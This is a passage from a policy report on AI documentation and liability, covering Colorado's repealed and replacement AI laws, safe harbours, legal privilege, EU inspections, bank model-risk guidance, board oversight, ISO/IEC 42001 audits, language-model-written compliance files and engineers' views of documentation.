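Colorado demanded more of companies in return for protection. The Colorado General Assembly's (2024) act required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A hospital using the hiring software would have needed a risk management programme, an impact assessment at least once a year, and notices to applicants. The programme had to be reasonable given the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, as well as the hospital's size and the system's use.

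A hospital that did all this would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Deployers and developers also had a separate affirmative defence if they could prove two things. The first was that they had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback they had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review. The second was that they otherwise complied with both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that was at least as strict or that the attorney general had designated.

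The act also required a deployer that discovered its system had caused discrimination to notify the attorney general within 90 days. Because the attorney general could sue companies over the faults they reported, this duty alone would have penalised them for looking. Under the defence, a company that looked for a fault, reported it and repaired it could escape liability.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* told the firm's clients that the act contained "strong safe harbors", which protect companies that meet set conditions. These did not satisfy business groups, which wrote to Governor Jared Polis a week after the signing that the legislature had left most of their concerns unaddressed, and warned of harm to companies large and small (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). Polis had signed the act "with reservations" about what he called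 a "complex compliance regime" (The Sum & Substance, *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). In June 2024, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised to revise the act and said they were open to delaying it (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024).

Two attempts at a deal failed in 2025, and legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection rights. The federal government moved to join the case. Levi and Ghaemmaghami write in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that this was the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law. The attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while a court considered xAI's request, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a bill that repealed the act before it took effect.

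Critics of the 2024 act had argued that it was unworkable, would stifle innovation and would burden smaller companies most. President Trump objected in particular to its discrimination duties, arguing that such laws threaten American competitiveness and impose race- and sex-conscious mandates on developers. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the act and its replacement, defended the new version as a compromise that still warns people when AI influences decisions about them. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

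On the other side, EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also criticised the many exemptions and the lack of a right for individuals to sue.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It requires notices, three years of records, and a chance to correct personal data and obtain human review after an unfavourable decision. It contains no framework defence, but companies have less need of one because the law does not impose a duty of care that they could breach. It also provides that complying with it is no defence to a violation of any other law.

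| | Texas act | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty relevant to hiring software | Do not discriminate intentionally | Take reasonable care against discrimination | Give notice, keep records, offer human review |
| Role of a framework | Makes an internal review count as discovery | Guides the risk programme and is a condition of the defence | None |
| Must the company find the violation to use the defence? | Probably | Yes | No such defence |
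| Must it also fix the violation? | The act does not require it | Yes | No such defence |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Repealed before taking effect | Applies from January 2027 |

Documentation of a system's intended use can still protect its developer under the new Colorado law. A developer is not liable under the law's discrimination provisions when a deployer uses its system in a way that the developer did not intend, document, market or contract for. If the hospital ignores the hiring company's manual and uses the ranking as an automatic cut-off, the manual may shift the liability to the hospital. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, the provider would have to deal with this foreseeable misuse itself. A developer in Colorado could therefore find it cheaper to protect itself by adding a sentence to the manual than by changing the interface.

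### When the record helps the other side

In American civil litigation, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. A risk register may therefore show that a company knew about a danger, how serious it thought the danger was, and what it declined to spend on a remedy. To avoid discouraging repairs, federal evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, but this protection does not cover a warning an engineer wrote before the injury.

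Published documents can have the same effect. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Altman of unfair and deceptive trade practices. The state's lawyers quote the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". They conclude that OpenAI has known about the danger for years. Knowledge also affects the penalties, because Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the defendant knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

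These are allegations, and the argument about knowledge has a weakness. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people, but its evidence of knowledge is a warning OpenAI published. Florida can answer that a technical report is a poor way to warn a parent or a teenager, and it points out that OpenAI's advertisements did not mention errors. Still, if a court accepted the report as proof of knowledge but gave OpenAI no credit for publishing it, other developers would have a reason to publish less.

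Florida also uses OpenAI's safety promises against it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and treated its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an afterthought. The state claims that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. It uses the framework to show what OpenAI had led people to expect, rather than suing for breach of the framework itself.

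This promise is only loosely connected to the alleged harms. According to Florida's complaint, the preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks, while most of the alleged injuries involve suicide, violence by individual users, and emotional dependence. OpenAI could argue that a fuller evaluation of catastrophic risks would not have prevented these injuries. But a deception claim concerns whether the company misled consumers about its testing, so Florida may not need to show that the missing tests would have prevented them.

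The case was still undecided when Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). Other states may copy Florida's approach. The press release announcing the Texas suit, which Klibanoff quotes, repeats a long sentence from the Florida complaint almost word for word.

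A company that wants to avoid such claims can keep its promises or make vaguer ones. "We conduct testing appropriate to the risk" is much harder to break than "We test every model for eight weeks", but it gives an engineer almost no guidance. Laws that require the largest developers to publish frontier safety frameworks make it harder for them to stay silent, but what they publish may still be vague.

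### Candour and legal privilege

These risks give lawyers a reason to discourage blunt writing. In the earlier example, an engineer recorded an unexplained fault in how the hiring software handled employment gaps and asked for another month. That record is most damaging if it ends there and the company releases the software the next day. A claimant can then point to the fault, the date and the request for more time, while the company has no recorded explanation for the release.

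Finishing the entry would be better than deleting it, which could be unlawful if the company expected a lawsuit. Managers could record that they considered a delay, chose to send every rejected applicant with a gap to a human recruiter, and would test again in a month. Reasonable care does not require a company to eliminate every risk, so a record of a risk and a sensible response to it can help in court. If the decision was defensible, the same record is useful to both the company's lawyer and the next engineer, who can learn from it what happened.

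When a company's decision was not defensible, the company may try to bring its analysis under legal privilege. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule gives some protection to material prepared for expected litigation. A company might therefore have its lawyers commission a bias test and receive the results.

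People may investigate a fault more honestly if they expect privilege to keep their words from being read out in court. Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so the company cannot hide the software's error rate by emailing it to a lawyer. The main drawback is that privilege can make the design harder to improve. A company that wants to preserve it will limit who sees the report, so the engineers who could fix the fault may get only an instruction to retrain the model, without the analysis behind it, and the hospital may get nothing.

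Privilege also conflicts with the framework defences. To prove that an internal review discovered a violation, a company has to disclose the review, and courts generally do not let a party rely on the helpful part of a privileged analysis while withholding the rest. This gives companies a reason to keep two records, a tidy log for outsiders and a frank analysis for the lawyers. Colorado's 2024 act addressed part of the problem by letting a company give its risk policy and impact assessments to the attorney general without waiving privilege, and by exempting those documents from the state's open records law. This made it safer for companies to be candid with the regulator but limited public scrutiny.

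The new Colorado law may discourage developers from testing for faults. The 2024 act required them to tell deployers about "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations, but its replacement covers only known ones, so a developer that does not test for a fault has less to disclose. If a developer tests, records a fault and fails to pass it on, the record may be evidence of a knowing violation, for which the attorney general does not have to offer the usual 60 days to cure.

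Keeping no records is legally risky too. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which covers software sold from December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A company without records also cannot prove any of the American defences. So the law does not consistently encourage companies to write less down. It is hardest on companies that record a fault and do nothing about it. That is reasonable, but a company can avoid that position either by fixing the fault or by never looking for it.

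### Do safe harbours buy care or paper?

Supporters of safe harbours can argue that without them the law punishes companies for looking for risks. Critics can reply that companies will do only what is needed to get the protection, which may be to write a policy. Both can be right, depending on the conditions a legislature attaches to the protection.

Suppose the hiring software is already in use and has a 20% chance of violating the law. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the authorities will find out and win $1 million. The company's expected liability for past use is 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million = $20,000. Testing costs $5,000, and fixing a fault costs $30,000, which adds an expected $6,000 because there is only a 20% chance of finding one. A written policy that nobody uses costs $3,000. These invented figures give the following expected costs, leaving future liability aside:

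| Legal rule | Do nothing | Test and fix | Write a policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $20,000 | $31,000 | $23,000 |
| Defence for finding and fixing the fault | $20,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Defence for having a policy | $20,000 | $31,000 | $3,000 |

A company that cares only about these costs does nothing if it has no defence, because fixing the fault does not remove liability for past use. Testing becomes its cheapest choice if the law offers a defence for finding and fixing the fault, but if having a policy is enough, its cheapest choice is to write a policy and not use it, which leaves the software as it was.

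Colorado's 2024 defence resembled the one in the middle row, but it also required compliance with the frameworks. If that added more than $9,000 to the cost of testing and fixing, doing nothing would again be cheaper. Adding paperwork to a sound condition may therefore reduce testing. The frameworks might justify the extra cost if they led companies to find faults they would otherwise miss, but they largely leave the choice of tests and thresholds to the company.

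The result also depends on enforcement. If the chance of a successful case fell from 10% to 5%, doing nothing would cost $10,000, slightly less than testing and fixing. The Texas cure period also lets a company wait for the attorney general's letter and then repair a curable violation within 60 days without paying a penalty, so it has little legal reason to look for violations beforehand. The calculation leaves out other motives for testing, such as customers asking for it or engineers wanting the product to work.

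By this reasoning, a safe harbour is more likely to make companies careful if they have to show a fault they found and evidence that they fixed it, because both are much harder to fake than a policy. If Texas courts require a company to have found the fault itself, the state's defence will reward companies for looking for faults, though not for fixing them. If following a framework is enough, the defence will mostly reward companies for producing documents.

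No direct evidence from either state settles the matter. Colorado's original defence never applied to anyone, and the Texas act is less than a year old. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has filed and how many companies failed to cure violations in time. Those figures will show how often the new law leads to enforcement, but the attorney general does not have to report whether any company changed its software.

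## What do regulators, boards and auditors do with the documentation?

Regulators, company directors and auditors use AI documentation to make decisions. A regulator may have to decide whether a product can stay on sale, or whether a bank manages its models safely. Directors decide whether to accept management's account of the risks, and auditors decide whether to recommend certification. All of them rely heavily on what the company has written, but they differ in how far they can check it against the system.

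### Market surveillance in the EU

Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. Article 74 of the AI Act sets out their powers over AI systems. They can exercise some of these powers remotely, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 74* (2026). The article's text, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require.

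Source code is harder to get. According to another law firm, CMS, the authority must give reasons, must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have tried the checks that the data and documentation allow. So an inspection is likely to begin with the technical file.

An inspector with access to the data can check the file's claims as well as read them. Suppose the hiring company's file reports that the retrained software wrongly rejected 20 of 2,000 applicants with an employment gap. The inspector can examine how the company decided who was suitable, and whether those 2,000 people resemble the applicants at a hospital. The most useful file for this purpose links each result to a software version, a data set and a test procedure, so that someone else can repeat the test.

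Under the Act, missing paperwork is itself a violation. If a provider has no technical documentation, the authority can require it to produce some, and can restrict sales if it does not. A complete file doesn't guarantee that the product stays on the market, because Article 82 lets an authority order a provider to act on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

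No one yet knows how inspectors will use the files. Article 74 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act, but the duty to keep a technical file does not apply yet. Article 74 requires the authorities to report each year on prohibited practices and matters relevant to competition law, but not on how often reading a file led a provider to change its system.

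### Bank examiners and SR 26-2

American bank supervisors have been reading model documentation for much longer. Their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, covered the statistical models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based.

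Examiners have to judge whether a bank manages its models so poorly that it is breaking the law or operating unsafely. Federal law gives them broad access to the bank's records and lets the bank show them privileged material without losing the privilege against anyone else. A bank can therefore be franker with its examiner than most companies can be with their regulators.

The guidance devotes only two sentences to documentation, listing three uses: supporting risk management, keeping operations going, and helping a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". The last use is the most valuable to an examiner. If a bank's credit model predicted 400 defaults among 10,000 self-employed borrowers and 700 defaulted, a good record would show who noticed, what they recommended, how the lending department replied, and who allowed the bank to keep using the model in the meantime. An examiner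 could then see whether the finding had changed anything.

SR 26-2 calls this kind of internal criticism "effective challenge". The people who do it need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validation reports don't meet this standard if the lending department ignores them all. The guidance also favours comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. If results drift outside the bank's performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

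The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. This could reduce the paperwork that banks produce only to satisfy examiners. It could also give the staff who check models less influence, since they can no longer warn a reluctant manager that the examiner will criticise the bank for skipping a step. The guidance is too recent for anyone to know which effect is larger.

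It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose their own controls for these systems. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly rejecting a creditworthy applicant fits this definition only if it also hurts the bank financially, so protecting the applicant falls mainly to fair-lending law.

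### Directors

SR 26-2 does not mention a bank's directors. Their duty to oversee risk comes largely from US state company law, especially Delaware's, since many large companies are incorporated there. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks to the board, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

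A 2019 case shows why a board needs to see risk information documented elsewhere in the company. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria, and a shareholder sued the company's directors. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The company answered that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because this compliance did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. An AI company with an excellent risk register could have the same problem if nobody reports its contents to the board.

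Directors can delay a launch, pay for more testing or replace the manager in charge. But they meet only a few times a year and see mostly what management selects for them. They can't read a technical file for every system, so they need summaries and a standard for judging the results. The board's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of the company's aims, is meant to provide that standard.

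Suppose the hiring company's board allows the software's rate of wrongly rejecting suitable applicants to be at most two percentage points higher for those with employment gaps than for others. The company has 20 customers, each with the same number of suitable applicants with gaps. At 19 of them, the rate is 5% for both groups. At the twentieth, the hospital, monitoring shows that the software wrongly rejects 3% of all applicants with gaps. Only a fifth of those applicants are suitable, so it wrongly rejects 15% of the suitable ones.

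| Figure given to the board | Suitable applicants with gaps | Other suitable applicants | Difference | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all customers | 5.5% | 5% | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| The hospital | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 2 points |

Both rows are accurate, but a board that sees only the average will think the software is well within its limit. With the second row, directors can decide, for example, whether to suspend the software at the hospital. A good summary reports every breach of the limit, with the name of the person responsible and a date for the repair, even if the average is within the limit. It is safer for someone other than the product's manager to prepare the summary.

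Directors also have a personal interest in these reports, since minutes showing that they discussed AI risk would help them in court. A reassuring presentation every quarter could be enough to produce such minutes. But directors who see a reported breach and do nothing come closer to the conscious neglect that can make them liable under *Caremark*. Surveys that cover only whether a board discusses AI cannot distinguish reassuring presentations from reports of breaches.

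### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

A company that wants a certificate for its AI management system hires a certifier, which sends auditors. An accreditation body checks the certifier. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* calls this a "chain of trust". BSI (2026), a certifier, announced in March that American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001.

The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors read the documentation on how the management system is designed and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they use interviews, observation and a review of records to find out whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* tells customers to expect auditors to discuss business strategy with top management, evaluate how the company treats risks, and check its selection of controls. The helpful records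 here are a procedure, evidence that staff followed it, and evidence that they dealt with the cases where they had not.

Auditors look at a sample. The rules for all management system audits, in Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), which is identical to the international text, warn that an audit is therefore no guarantee of full conformity. If the hiring company made 40 releases in a year and skipped the fairness test for two of them, an auditor who picks eight at random will miss both with a probability of

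(32/40) × (31/39) ≈ 64%

A nonconformity is a failure by the company to meet a requirement. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor otherwise, though several minor ones on the same subject can together count as a major one. The company has to analyse the cause of each. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the company's plan for correcting it.

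After certification, yearly surveillance audits must cover complaints, changes, internal audits and what the company did about earlier findings, but they need not cover the whole system. Certifiers can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Certifiers had no international standard specifically for AI audits until July 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 then added AI requirements to the general audit rules so that auditors would have the specialised knowledge they need (ISO, 2025). ANAB, the American accreditation body, lists the standard among its requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces many of the standard's clauses in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

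Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The team as a whole must know about bias, data quality and machine learning, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. Team leaders normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits are enough during a transition period that runs into 2027. One year of AI experience is not much for someone judging a complicated model, although a technical expert can join the team to advise.

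A certifier may not sell its client consulting on AI or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits. These rules protect the auditor's independence, which is already under some strain because the client pays for the audit. They also limit what an engineer can learn from the audit. Auditors may point out opportunities for improvement, but they may not suggest what caused a nonconformity or recommend a specific solution, even if they know one.

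A company can get certified without showing auditors its source code or raw data. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company wants to withhold these or any other sensitive material. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the company adequately without the material, the audit can't go ahead until the company grants access.

Evidence that a company followed a process doesn't show that its system performs well, partly because companies set their own criteria. A company that allows a difference of 20 percentage points between groups can earn a certificate as readily as one that allows two. A strict limit doesn't guarantee good performance either, since a company can run every test correctly on applicants who are nothing like its customers' applicants.

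Still, a certification audit covers more than missing documents, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its AI management system. If one objective is to keep the difference below two points at every customer, the hospital's result shows that the company missed it, and the auditor should find out what the company did next. The audit comes much closer to assessing the system's performance when the company has set a measurable objective, but the auditor will usually read the company's test results rather than repeat the tests. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products or services.

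### When language models write and assess the documents

Regulators, boards and auditors have reason to assume that whoever wrote a detailed, coherent file knew something about the system. Language models have made that assumption much less reliable. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for high-risk AI systems that do not exist.

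The model first invented systems for eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. The researchers then gave it one of five articles of the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management or human oversight, and it planned whether and how the system would violate that article. Finally, it wrote the excerpt from the point of view of a provider trying to show compliance. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

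Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, rated how plausible each excerpt was as something a large company might give an assessor. Three people read each excerpt, and the median score was 4 out of 5. The study shows that a cheap model could produce documentation that looked realistic to legally trained readers, and models have improved greatly since. It did not test whether experts could tell the excerpts from genuine files, which companies seldom publish.

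The readers also scored from 1 to 5 how likely each system was to comply with the article. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For one credit-scoring system, two readers gave the highest score for compliance with Article 9 and the third gave the lowest. Readers have no court rulings or finished technical standards to go by, so a provider's result may depend a good deal on who reads its file.

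Marino and colleagues then gave ten language models the same task and compared their scores with the median human score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement with the median was 0.863 out of 1 on a measure that penalises large differences more heavily. The weakest model, OpenAI's o3 mini, reached 0.624, rating 54% of the excerpts above the human median and about 2% below it. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it scored less leniently but agreed less with the humans.

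These results are good for machines reading documents, and models from late 2026 would probably do better. But the results only measure agreement about a text. An inspector most needs to know whether a file describes the real software accurately, and neither the lawyers nor the models could check this because the systems were fictional.

Cheap writing reduces a file's value as evidence even if every sentence in it is well written. Suppose half of all providers test their systems carefully. Before language models, 90% of the careful providers and 30% of the careless ones could produce a convincing file. An inspector who saw a convincing file could then work out the chance that its provider was careful:

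0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If language models raise those figures to 95% and 90%, the same calculation gives about 51%. The inspector then learns almost nothing from the file, because nearly every provider can produce one. The percentages are invented, but the file becomes less informative whenever the new tools help careless providers more than careful ones.

Using a language model to write documentation also has benefits. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, a heavy burden for a small company. An engineer who has done the tests but hates writing can now use a model to produce a clear report in minutes. The model can also find gaps, such as a risk with no test, while there is still time to run the test.

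A company can use the same tool to revise the wording until the model gives it a high score, without changing the software. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation like this to get a favourable assessment. This would be easiest if they knew which model the authority used. Lying is risky because the AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies), for misleading answers to an authority's requests. But a company can describe weak testing in impressive language without lying.

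Records that can be checked against something outside the text keep more of their value. An inspector can rerun a test on the original data, compare a report's date with the software's version history, or ask the hospital what complaints it received. An auditor can interview the engineer who supposedly approved the release. An auditor with time to read the records of only eight releases could also have a language model compare the records of all 40 with the test logs, which would make the two releases without a fairness test much harder to miss.

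## What do engineers get from the documentation?

Engineers supply most of the facts in the files that inspectors and auditors read. A small body of research looks at whether those files also help engineers build better systems. Most of it consists of interviews and workshops, the largest with 48 people, so it is better evidence of what engineers think about documentation than of what they do with it. The engineers in these studies value records that help them find faults or that serve the people using the product much more than files they put together afterwards for someone else.

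### A start-up sorts the AI Act's requirements

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a start-up that makes AI products for training and guiding industrial workers. It has about ten people in development and related roles and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. None of its products is high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case that changed.

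Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, so the researchers had access to meetings and follow-up work that companies seldom show outsiders. But Jarvers also had a professional interest in the project going well. To offset this, an outside researcher helped run the workshop and took separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no ties to the company, reviewed the work every week.

Jarvers condensed the parts of the Act that matter most to developers into 14 requirements. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on them. Working in small groups, they wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and proposed ways to meet it. All eight then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed.

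The team rated telling users that they are dealing with AI, designing for human oversight and writing instructions for use as high in impact and fairly low in effort. It also rated logging, performance testing and robustness as high in impact, but expected them to take more work. It rated technical documentation (Article 11), data governance (Article 10) and formal risk management (Article 9) as low in impact and high in effort, a combination labelled "Money Pit" on the chart. The team therefore saw the least value in the duties that generate much of the Act's paperwork.

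The chart shows what eight people expected. To find out what happened when they carried out the proposals, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tracked three pieces of work over the next eight weeks.

| Work | Requirement | Time | Change to the product | What the team got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a monitoring tool | Logging (Article 12) | About 32 hours | New logging throughout | A way to trace errors |
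| Checking how the product discloses AI | Disclosure (Article 50) | About 2 hours | None | Confirmation that it already complied |
| Drawing diagrams of the software | Technical documentation (Article 11) | About 8 hours | None | "Negligible" value beyond compliance |

### Convergence, existing practice and disconnection

The monitoring tool is an example of what Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos call convergence, where a legal requirement and the team's own priorities lead to the same work. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and monitor how it performs in use. The developers wanted similar records for debugging, because they had relied on customers' descriptions of errors, which were often incomplete.

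Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a language model's inputs and outputs at each step. They ran into a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer deadline was close. They finished in time, and one engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened."

This is the clearest case in the study where a legal duty coincided with a change to the system itself. It is weaker evidence that the duty caused the change, because the team had already planned to install the tool for debugging. The Act may have made the job a higher priority or helped to justify the 32 hours, but the company might have done the same work a month later without it.

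The second pattern is existing practice, where the team already meets a requirement and only has to document it. The company's chatbot had a name and an icon that made it obvious users were dealing with AI, and its opening message warned them to check the results. An audit confirmed that this was enough. The team had ranked disclosure as high-impact, but the compliance work changed nothing in the product. The ranking seems to reflect how much the developers cared about informing users rather than how much the requirement would add.

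In the third pattern, disconnection, developers see no link between the requirement and the quality of the product. To begin the technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and worked with them on diagrams of how the parts of the software fit together. The developers accepted that the diagrams might help new colleagues or customers, but did not think this justified the effort, and worried about having to keep the diagrams current. They felt much the same about formal risk management. They already looked for risks when they tested, debugged and reviewed code, and saw the process in Article 9 as rigid and meant for auditors.

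Unclear law caused some of the disconnection. The company builds on models that other firms trained, so its developers struggled to work out what the rules on training data required of them. Twenty months after the Act became law, the European Commission had still not published the simplified form for small companies. A company that wrote a full file in the meantime risked having to redo it.

The developers' low opinion of these two duties deserves some weight, since they know their product and their schedule. But the three who helped with the diagrams already understood the software and had the least to learn from them. A developer who joined a year later might find the diagrams more useful. The argument that debugging already covers risk is also incomplete, because debugging starts from a visible problem, such as a crash or a customer complaint. The hypothetical hiring software that wrongly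 rejected people with employment gaps would have produced no error message, and few of those people would have known to complain. A formal process that made the team list the groups it might harm could find such a fault. The start-up's products carried less risk of this kind, so its developers had less reason to want such a process.

The workshop did improve some attitudes. One participant had not realised "how much we have in common with the law", and another now saw governance as less of a "necessary evil". But seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. They gave these answers on the day of the workshop, under their own names, in a survey run by a colleague responsible for governance. It is not known whether the improvement lasted.

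The company had a certificate, but its risk process had not reached the developers. According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, AI governance had existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. One action from the workshop was to tell the team about the company's existing risk management system.

### Records made at the time and records made later

Larger companies have more staff for this work, but their engineers describe similar problems. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU who work with machine learning or oversee it. Ten had data or engineering jobs in fields such as banking, retail and health, and four did legal and compliance work in the audit industry. Each interview lasted about an hour and included hypothetical situations, such as preparing for an audit.

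The interviewees could produce some evidence for an auditor, such as accuracy checks and examples of bias tests. Many admitted they could not produce a full account from data collection to the finished model. One engineer could show only "what we tested last month", not what had happened at every step. Another joked that reconstructing the history of one data set would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. The existing documentation was scattered across code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis, and the versions did not agree.

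People usually wrote these documents after the work was done. A data scientist at a bank spent weeks every year on a 200-page report that translated the technical work into plain language for compliance. The same person also had to work out why certain fields were in a model, and called this "detective work we shouldn't have to do". The team's tools recorded what had changed between versions, but not why.

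The missing reason for a change can matter to an engineer as much as to an auditor. Suppose the hiring company's version history shows that in March somebody removed the length of an applicant's employment gap from the software's inputs. Two years later, a new engineer finds that putting it back makes the software slightly better at predicting which applicants recruiters choose. If the history records only the deletion, restoring the input looks like an improvement, and the person who knew why it was removed may have left. A sentence explaining that the input had caused the software to reject a quarter of suitable applicants with gaps would probably stop the engineer, and would have taken a minute to write in March.

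Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, found the same problem in earlier research. Their report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence about documentation in use. They found that practitioners often forget details they did not record during development, and that reconstructing those details later is slow and prone to error. This most affects information about the development process, because nobody can recover it by examining the finished system.

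Engineers usually want documentation to be automated. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) presents templates for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires and reports interviews about them with 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry. It concludes that developers would record information mainly if software generated it while they were coding and sent it straight to a report.

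Automated documentation suits test results, software versions and settings. It works less well for the reasons behind a decision, which Winecoff and Bogen describe as hard to automate and often crucial for judging potential harm. They warn that when companies neglect documentation, the parts people have to write by hand are the most likely to go out of date, including some of the most important for managing risk. Two of Wang and Groth's interviewees reported that AI assistants could summarise code but could not keep documents up to date as a system changed. Those interviews took place in 2025, and AI coding tools have improved a great deal since. An AI agent that changes the code could now also record the instruction that led to the change, but it could not supply a reason that nobody had given it.

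Wang and Groth had to rely on interviewees' accounts because they could not inspect the companies' systems. They recruited through professional contacts and events, and most of the interviewees worked for large firms. People who agree to discuss compliance for an hour may take it more seriously than their colleagues. If so, records could usually be worse than these accounts suggest.

Timing also affects whether a document can influence a decision. Data and legal teams in Wang and Groth's study both wanted to work together earlier. When compliance staff joined late, engineers struggled to change a system's design under time pressure. One compliance specialist described teams that, once lawyers had approved the first design, felt free to do whatever they wanted until the next major review.

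Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) had already suggested a remedy in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They developed a fairness checklist through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The participants felt strongly that the checklist had to fit their existing work, so the researchers arranged it by stage of development and identified "pause points", moments when a team already stops before moving on and can therefore ask about harm without halting the project.

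This matters because speaking up can be risky. Participants said that fairness work depended on committed individuals, some of whom feared for their careers. One described being "this annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no checkpoint where someone was supposed to raise a concern. Another said that teams dropped work outside the official process first when time ran short. These accounts suggest that a required record may help engineers more by making it legitimate to ask awkward questions than by giving them information. However, Madaio and colleagues asked people how they expected a checklist to work and did not follow teams that used one.

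### Specific enough to act on

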